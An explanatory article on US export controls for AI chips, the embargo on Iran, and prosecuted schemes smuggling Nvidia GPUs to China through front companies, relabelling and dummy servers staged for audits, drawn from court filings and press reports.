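# AI chip smuggling and Iran's access to AI hardware under export controls

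## AI chips, US export controls and the embargo on Iran

AI chip smuggling is the illegal shipment of advanced artificial intelligence processors to countries or buyers barred by export controls. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries, users or uses. American controls matter most here because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. It has kept Iran under an embargo, a near-total ban on trade, since 1995. Court cases and press investigations have documented chip smuggling to China in some depth. There is much less public evidence of restricted AI chips reaching Iran, and researchers must piece together what hardware the country has from scattered indictments, sanctions notices and news reports.

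### What an AI chip is and how it reaches a buyer

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images, and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. A model consists largely of tables of numbers, called weights, and training or running it essentially means multiplying such tables together and adding up the results. A GPU can do thousands of these calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor can do only a few.

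A single GPU has too little memory to train a large model and would take too long. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes. Training also requires storing a correction for every weight and a running record of past corrections, which under common methods brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes. That would fill fourteen H100s before training begins. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 sustains roughly 400 trillion operations a second on such work, so a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years, and Meta used up to 16,000 of them.

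Chips that work on the same model have to exchange results at every step, and they sit idle while they wait for each other. Makers therefore fit them with special fast connections. Nvidia (2020) reported that its own link, NVLink, ran at 600 gigabytes per second on the A100, the H100's predecessor, almost ten times the speed of the standard connection inside a computer.

Most buyers get AI chips already installed in servers, which are complete computers for data centres. Nvidia designs its GPUs, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Computer makers such as Supermicro and Dell then mount them in servers, commonly eight to a server, and customers connect the servers into clusters. The largest cloud companies deal directly with the makers. Others buy from distributors, or from resellers who bought from a distributor, so a server can change hands several times and cross several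 borders before anyone uses it.

That chain leaves room for diversion, which means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared. A front company buys goods in its own name for a hidden customer, while transshipment routes them through a third country to their real destination. Officials can make an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared, but they need to know which site to inspect. The Chip Security Act aims to address this gap with technical means of locating chips.

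### Measuring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, needs a number that separates such chips from ordinary electronics. It uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition now in use comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

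MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps (D = A × B + C) the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, though many chips give the same result at each one because halving the bit length doubles the speed.

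The main threshold is 4,800. BIS illustrates it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8.

Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its 8-bit speed of 624 trillion operations per second gives the same result (624 × 8). The chip exceeds the threshold by 4 percent. The A800, a version that Nvidia made for China, has the same speed and therefore the same TPP.

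Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the figure BIS counts. According to a footnote in an early datasheet from Nvidia (2024), the listed speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and halves without it. BIS accepts only the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

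| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, no sparsity | TPP | NVLink speed | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Required | Required |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Not required | Required |
| H100 | about 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Required | Required |

### Why the A800 was legal for a year

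The last two columns differ because the first rule required a chip to meet both thresholds. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it both reached 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS was concerned about mass surveillance and military uses, such as simulating nuclear explosions and designing hypersonic missiles. It would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

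Nvidia already had a chip that fell outside the rule, the A800. Washington had told the company in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences, and AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports Nvidia's confirmation that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* reports that the new chip moved data at 400 gigabytes per second. The rule counted all of a chip's connections together, but adding the standard link's 64 gigabytes per second brought the A800 to only 464, well under the limit. The chip therefore met only one of the two conditions for control. Its computing specifications, listed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, match the A100's.

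A Chinese buyer thus got the whole processor with links a third slower. The slower links delay training less if engineers divide the model so that less data passes between chips. In its 2023 rule, BIS wrote that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and it dropped the link-speed test. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around link speed. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, now needed a licence on that measure alone, as did the H800, the cut-down version of the H100.

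BIS published the new export rules in October 2023, to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately. Until then, sales of the A800 to ordinary Chinese customers had been lawful for about a year, so an A800 in a Chinese data centre is not evidence of smuggling unless someone can show that it arrived after the requirement took effect.

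The 2023 rule also blocked a workaround that Nvidia had not yet used. Buyers could in principle have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones, so BIS added a measure called "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6. A lighter tier of controls covers some chips below that density. Gaming chips are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card exceeds that limit, at about 5,300.

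The 2022 licence requirement covered China, and BIS soon added Macau. In 2023 BIS also extended the requirement to several groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, because it was worried about transshipment and about Chinese companies running data centres abroad. It would generally approve applications for countries not under a US arms embargo. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

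### From prohibition to licensed sales

For two years after that, policy towards China mostly tightened. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025, then relented that summer. A larger reversal came with the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory and so has the same TPP of about 15,800. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to that effect the following month, as described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

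The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a license, but the rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the old threshold but still excludes Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. An applicant must show that its exports will not delay American customers' orders, and may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of each shipment. The applicant must also list any remote users (people who would use the chips over the internet) who are based, or whose parent company is based,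 in China, Iran or a few other places.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country to qualify, and they are subject to a 25 percent tariff when they do.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and other models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, put the number of approved Chinese buyers at ten. It also reported that Beijing was restricting imports, and that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to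 enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion in sales cannot account for all of these chips, because that would be $4,000 apiece, a fraction of what an H200 costs. If Reuters' count is right, most of the Hong Kong stock was sold in another quarter or has not been sold yet.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that she gave no reason. A day earlier BIS had issued an interim rule against Chinese companies remotely accessing chips in data centres abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, vetted Chinese firms could still legally receive the H200 and H20, both Hopper chips, under licence, while Blackwell and its successor Rubin remained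 barred.

### The embargo on Iran

The 4,800 threshold hardly matters for Iran, because the US ban covers nearly all goods, technology and services. The ban dates from an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 and is set out in the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces. Americans, wherever they live, may not sell to Iran without authorisation. Nor may they ship goods to a third country if they know, or have reason to know, that the goods will go on to Iran. Since 2012 the ban has also applied to foreign companies that Americans own or control. OFAC makes exceptions for food, medicine, and the phones, ordinary laptops and software that Iranians use to communicate, but not for data-centre accelerators.

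Different rules apply to a trader in Dubai or Istanbul with no American owner. OFAC forbids foreigners to re-export to Iran goods that came from the United States if they know or have reason to know the destination, and if the goods already needed a US licence for export to Iran. The ban does not apply if a foreign manufacturer has substantially transformed the goods, or has built them into a product of which they make up less than 10 percent by value. These exceptions are little help with AI servers, because accelerators make up most of a server's value.

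Some chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other companies assemble the servers in Asia. BIS regulates these chips through its "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US jurisdiction to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. In 2022 it wrote one of these rules for advanced chips bound for China, and in 2023 it widened that rule to groups of countries that include Iran.

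The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has a separate list of low-grade electronics that need a licence for export to Iran on anti-terrorism grounds. The threshold for chips on this list is 8 trillion operations per second, compared with a main threshold for China of 600 trillion at 8 bits. The Iran list also covers any microprocessor with a clock rate above 25 megahertz, a speed that desktop computers passed around 1990. OFAC's general embargo still applies to electronics below these thresholds.

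The laws therefore treat the same chip differently depending on whether it is going to China or Iran. A Chinese company could buy an A800 openly in early 2023, and one of the approved firms could buy an H200 in the autumn of 2026. Iranian buyers have had no such legal route to any data-centre GPU from a seller subject to US law. Because the embargo is so broad, a conviction for exporting "computing equipment" to Iran may concern ordinary machines and does not by itself show that Iran obtained an AI accelerator.

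Several agencies share the work:

- BIS decides what needs a licence, reviews applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, carries out end-use checks, and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- OFAC grants or refuses permission for trade with Iran, and BIS accepts its decision so that exporters need not apply twice. OFAC also freezes the assets of people and companies it puts on its sanctions list, including foreigners who have broken no American criminal law.
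- The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and BIS's own agents investigate, and customs officers can detain a shipment.
- Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

The maximum penalties under the export control law and the sanctions law are nearly the same, at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. The agencies can also impose civil fines without proving intent. In 2025 the maximum civil fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. BIS can also bar an offender from handling any American exports. Being put on OFAC's sanctions list is often the heaviest penalty available against a foreign trader whom no court can reach, because banks that use dollars will then refuse the trader's business.

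On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" clause of Security Council Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and on 27 September, New York time, six older UN sanctions resolutions came back into force. The resolutions forbid supplies to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, restrict the arms trade and freeze the assets of listed people and organisations. They are not a general embargo, and their lists do not cover AI accelerators as a class. In practice, they give governments that have no embargo of their own a legal ground to stop a shipment to a listed buyer. Russia and China reject the snapback as void, so China, the most likely alternative supplier of AI hardware, does not consider itself bound.

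### War and blockade

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. A longer war began with a joint US-Israeli attack on 28 February 2026, a date given in *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. After talks in Islamabad in April failed to produce a lasting settlement, the United States began to blockade Iranian ports, then later suspended the blockade for about a month under an interim deal, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*. The deal unravelled, and the US military reimposed the blockade on 15 July, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). The blockade was still in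 force on 4 December 2026, when CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that at least 163 vessels had been turned away. There was still no settlement, and attacks on shipping continued. Iran was holding to seven conditions for reopening the strait, and Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

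## Relabelled chips: Operation Gatekeeper and the Janford Realtor case

On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, the Justice Department said that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China. One man and his company had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors had also charged two other men, who deny the charges. The guilty pleas therefore establish only part of the account, and the rest relies on sworn statements by federal agents.

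### What Hao Global admitted

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global LLC pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The offences ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that the company was inactive until he began buying chips, and that he ran it from a vacant office suite near Houston. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney there, said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to the public broadcaster KEDT (2025).

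The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) cites Hsu's plea agreement, in which he admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 GPUs for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The first lot, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a server circuit board that carries up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the lie made the order appear not to need one. He then sent shipping papers that described the goods as "Computer Servers". The boards left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong, where exports require a licence, as they do to the rest of China.

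Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user for a second order, worth $55.6 million. The 300 baseboards were to carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The real customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. In all, Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China. The Wire China traces the money to two Chinese companies, which paid through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

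In Atlanta on 24 February 2025, BIS agents stopped a shipment from the second order. Covering Katy News reports that it contained 32 chips, while The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which would hold up to 256 chips. The shipment is more likely to have contained baseboards, because Hsu and Lenovo had agreed on 32 of them as the first instalment.

The often-quoted $160 million is the value of what Hsu ordered. CyberScoop reported it as the value of chips sold to Chinese businesses, but Hao Global paid Lenovo only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, which is roughly 2,200 chips at the orders' average price of about $23,000 per chip.

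Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether the company should have checked more carefully. *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is American.

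Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling, though he had agreed to cooperate and could receive less. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but there appears to be no public report of a sentence. In a separate California case, a judge gave a fairly lenient sentence of a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

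### The SANDKYAN labels

After the Atlanta detention, Hsu began sending goods through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, directed other members of the network in disguising Nvidia chips there. The Wire China describes Gong as a former IBM engineer whose company provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses.

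The main account is *Criminal Complaint*, by BIS special agent O'Neill (2025). Gong allegedly recruited workers through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". They covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand agents could find no trace of. New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group". One worker told agents that he had done four or five such jobs for Gong, who never explained the purpose, and that he suspected "it was not a good thing".

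The false description then went into the export filings. From 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company declared "adapter" goods that needed no licence, left the export classification number blank, and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The Colorado address of the company named as exporter was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. A bill of lading from the same month listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" for the Hong Kong logistics company. Agents did not see what was in that shipment, but O'Neill infers from the matching description that it contained Nvidia GPUs.

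These filings continued for two months, until 10 May 2025, when someone told agents that pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. A representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told the agents that more were on the way and that "engineers" would inspect them in two days. On 12 May an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin went to the warehouse and watched two workers changing the labels. When he asked why, one of them said it was for "export purposes". BIS took the goods away the next day.

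### A ransom paid to the government

The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it. One of them offered him $1 million to return it if their own inspectors could check the contents first, according to *Criminal Complaint* by Fox (2025), a second BIS agent.

Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. Prosecutors allege that he arranged the six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. A contact asked him to make sure that they said nothing about China or where the goods were going, and he replied "Alright". On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes and compared them with photographs of the relabelled boards. The $1 million then arrived in a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The next morning, three trucks came for the goods, and BIS agents arrived and formally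 detained everything.

The seized hardware was worth about $30.3 million and included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Supermicro servers and 14 boxes of ten H200s each. Not all of it came through Hsu. Agents found shipping papers from a Massachusetts retailer, and an invoice for 100 H200s that listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination.

Yuan's colleagues next discussed how to get the goods released. One circulated a document that proposed presenting Yuan's company as the customer. It expressed concern that the nominal owner was "actually a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". Prosecutors treat Yuan's part in these talks as evidence of conspiracy. That reading is open to dispute, because in his own messages he had asked colleagues to work out an answer "based on the facts" and warned that altering the documents would look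 obvious.

Agents also followed a smaller consignment from the Virginia office, where an employee was secretly helping them. A contact in China had told the employee to replace the Nvidia labels. Yuan allegedly let the employee remove the labels but did not want false ones added, in case they looked suspicious. The goods reached a New Jersey warehouse that handled only imports, where agents found them labelled as "contactor controllers" for a company in Germany. After the agents' visit, the paperwork listed a buyer in Taiwan instead. When BIS opened the boxes on 10 June, it found 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

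The U.S. Department of Justice puts the total seized at more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The New Jersey goods, the 85 A100s and the ransom come to about $32 million. Thirty-two baseboards in Atlanta would add about $6 million at Lenovo's price. That leaves at least $12 million that the two complaints do not describe.

Gong faces up to ten years in prison for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to twenty for conspiring to violate the export control law. Both had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China reported on the case on 1 March 2026. No verdict appears to have been reported since.

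### Janford Realtor

Less than three weeks before the Gatekeeper announcement, federal agents arrested four people in a case involving Janford Realtor, a Tampa company. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned it. Prosecutors allege that they and Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, used it as a front to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

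The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied some of the GPUs through his Alabama electronics company. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that his LinkedIn profile named a company called Bitworks and listed him as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company. Corvex said it had withdrawn a job offer to him and had no part in the alleged scheme.

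The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Maruccia reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the 50 H200s had reached China, but prosecutors count them among the failed exports and have asked the court to let the government keep them.

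The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China, and Maruccia reports that Janford paid Raymond's company about $2 million. Prosecutors say the group drew up fake contracts and lied about the destination on export papers, but do not allege that anyone relabelled the chips. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how investigators found the scheme.

Ho faces the most charges, including four counts of illegal export and nine of money laundering. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) still described the case as allegations in May 2026, and there appears to be no public report of a plea, trial or sentence.

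### "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA"

Smuggling is a crime only if the smuggler knows the export is illegal, and brokers often claim they did not understand the rules. Messages in a March 2026 complaint against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English make that defence hard to sustain.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English used a Thai company's name to order 750 servers from a California company for about $170 million in October 2023. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

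In March 2024 Kelly sent Zheng a draft message to potential partners. It described China as "a banned country for distribution" and offered "millions of dollars in profits per order" to anyone who would find customers or act as a "pass through". Zheng answered within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He said that mentioning it would draw the US government's attention to an "embargo" violation. The rule was a licensing requirement, not an embargo, but his reply shows that he knew the sale was forbidden. When Kelly replied that they had already told other people, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

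No servers left the country. English had asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about a compliance review, and the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai user. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also fell through.

Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. A complaint is enough for an arrest, but a serious federal case normally needs a grand jury indictment before trial. Gerut reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. Public reports do not make clear whether the government brought them.

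### What small brokers can supply

A broker with a shell company and money from abroad can buy real data-centre hardware, but only in limited batches. The largest alleged operation by a small firm is Greg Lui's. Lui owns Earthmade Computer in California, and prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

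The table compares prices, assuming eight GPUs to each baseboard or server.

| Lot | Value | Per GPU | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's first order: 480 H100s on baseboards | $10.8 million | $22,500 | Reached Hong Kong (admitted) |
| Hao Global's second order: 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s on baseboards | $55.6 million | about $23,200 | BIS stopped a shipment in Atlanta |
| Earthmade: 216 H100s in servers | $7.6 million | about $35,200, including the server | Reached China (alleged) |
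| Consignment from Yuan's office: 85 A100s | $663,000 | $7,800 | BIS detained it |

How much these quantities matter depends on what the chips are used for. If one buyer had all of the roughly 2,200 chips that Hsu got to China and linked them well, they could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in about 16 months. All 7,000 would take about five months, and a single H100 about 3,000 years. But Hsu had at least two customers, and leading developers now want far larger clusters. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this are unlikely to supply the hundred thousand or more GPUs needed for frontier models. He thought research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters, might still be getting chips in these quantities. Larger volumes would probably require help from inside a manufacturer, as prosecutors allege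 in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case.

Nvidia's spokesman told The Wire China that building a data centre from smuggled chips was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are complex systems and the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Hsu's customers did face practical difficulties. They were getting baseboards, so they still had to find compatible servers, cooling and networking, and they could not send a faulty board back to Nvidia.

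The prices are evidence against the economic half of the argument. Lenovo thought it was making an ordinary American sale, so the Chinese buyers paid at least the normal price, plus the cost of brokers and detours. They also sent much of the money before they had the chips. When they thought that $30 million worth of goods had been stolen, they paid another $1 million to get them back. Buyers who expected the hardware to be useless without a warranty would hardly have done that. They could also protect themselves against failures by buying one spare board for every ten, which would add 10 percent to the cost of the boards.

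The payments are weaker evidence of how well the chips work once installed. Fortune Global is a logistics company and may have been buying for resale. If so, the price reflects what it expected the next customer to pay. Neither O'Neill nor Fox traces any of the chips to a working data centre. Nvidia had a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since it was lobbying for permission to sell more to China legally.

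## Dummy servers: the Supermicro case

Small brokers have to deceive the company that sells them the hardware, but in the largest American case by value, prosecutors say that people inside the seller took part in the scheme. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed charges in New York against three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang is still at large, so most of the account is still alleged.

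### The orders

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a company in Southeast Asia what to order from Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1", but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that it was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

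Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not put a figure on the diversion for any other period, though headlines often give the full $2.5 billion as the value smuggled. Company-1 had been a much smaller buyer a year earlier. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that it ranked eleventh among Supermicro's customers in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of Supermicro's revenue.

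The AI Diffusion Framework probably caused the rush in the spring of 2025. Washington had announced it that January, and from May it would have required licences for AI chips going to most of the world, including Southeast Asia. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Liaw texted a Company-1 executive, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. A few days later he promised to ship 512 B200s, enough to fill 64 servers, by February. BIS dropped the framework in May before it took effect.

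In March the executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and he replied with a string of sobbing emojis.

These messages alone do not prove wrongdoing, since hurrying to ship before a new rule takes effect is lawful and news of arrests might alarm an honest seller too. They look more incriminating alongside other exchanges prosecutors describe, in which the defendants, the buyer's executives and the brokers allegedly discussed where in China to send the servers.

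### Paperwork and the compliance team

If Company-1 was in Thailand, a genuine sale to it needed no licence at the time, so the purchase orders only had to show that Company-1 was buying the servers for its own use. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming it as the end user, much as Hsu had named a false American end user to Lenovo.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers. The defendants also used encrypted apps to draft false answers to questions about Company-1's business, and pressed compliance staff to release the shipments.

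Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Supermicro to conduct the first audit, in late 2024. That year, a board member reviewed 11 of the company's export transactions in a separate inquiry and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time.

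Supermicro's compliance staff had noticed enough to stop shipments and demand audits, so an outside expert was a little harsh in telling Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. When the broker Zheng and his partners tried to buy 750 servers in a Thai company's name, the seller's compliance review helped to stop the order. They had nobody inside the seller to argue for them, whereas at Supermicro a senior vice president who had helped found the company allegedly pressed for the servers' release.

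### The 2,107 servers

Supermicro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had gone to China by then, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun said the job would need about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. A Supermicro compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

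Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. "That's spectacular!" Liaw replied, and he placed new orders within days.

The count of 2,107 therefore comes from Supermicro's own audit, not the federal inspection that followed in December. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* likewise attributes it to the company's compliance team. At $282,000 each, the price of an H100 server in the California case against Greg Lui, 2,107 servers would be worth about $600 million. Even if all of them had been genuine, they would have accounted for perhaps a quarter of the value of Company-1's purchases over the two years, or somewhat more if the boxes were supposed to hold more expensive B200 servers.

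In December BIS sent its own officer. The day before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again, using a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. When the officer came, Sun introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

It is less clear whether the officer believed him. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and a grand jury indicted the three men only three months later. But Supermicro's chief executive has written that the scheme deceived federal authorities as well as his own staff. The Justice Department has published stills from the cameras, but its announcement does not explain whose cameras they were or when investigators obtained the recordings.

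### What an end-use check can establish

BIS makes end-use checks at two points. Before granting a licence, it may send someone to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, done after delivery, an officer checks whether the goods arrived and whether the declared buyer still has them and is using them as declared. The officer typically compares quantities and serial numbers with the export papers, inspects the equipment and questions the staff. BIS usually has to arrange these visits in advance because its officers are working on foreign territory.

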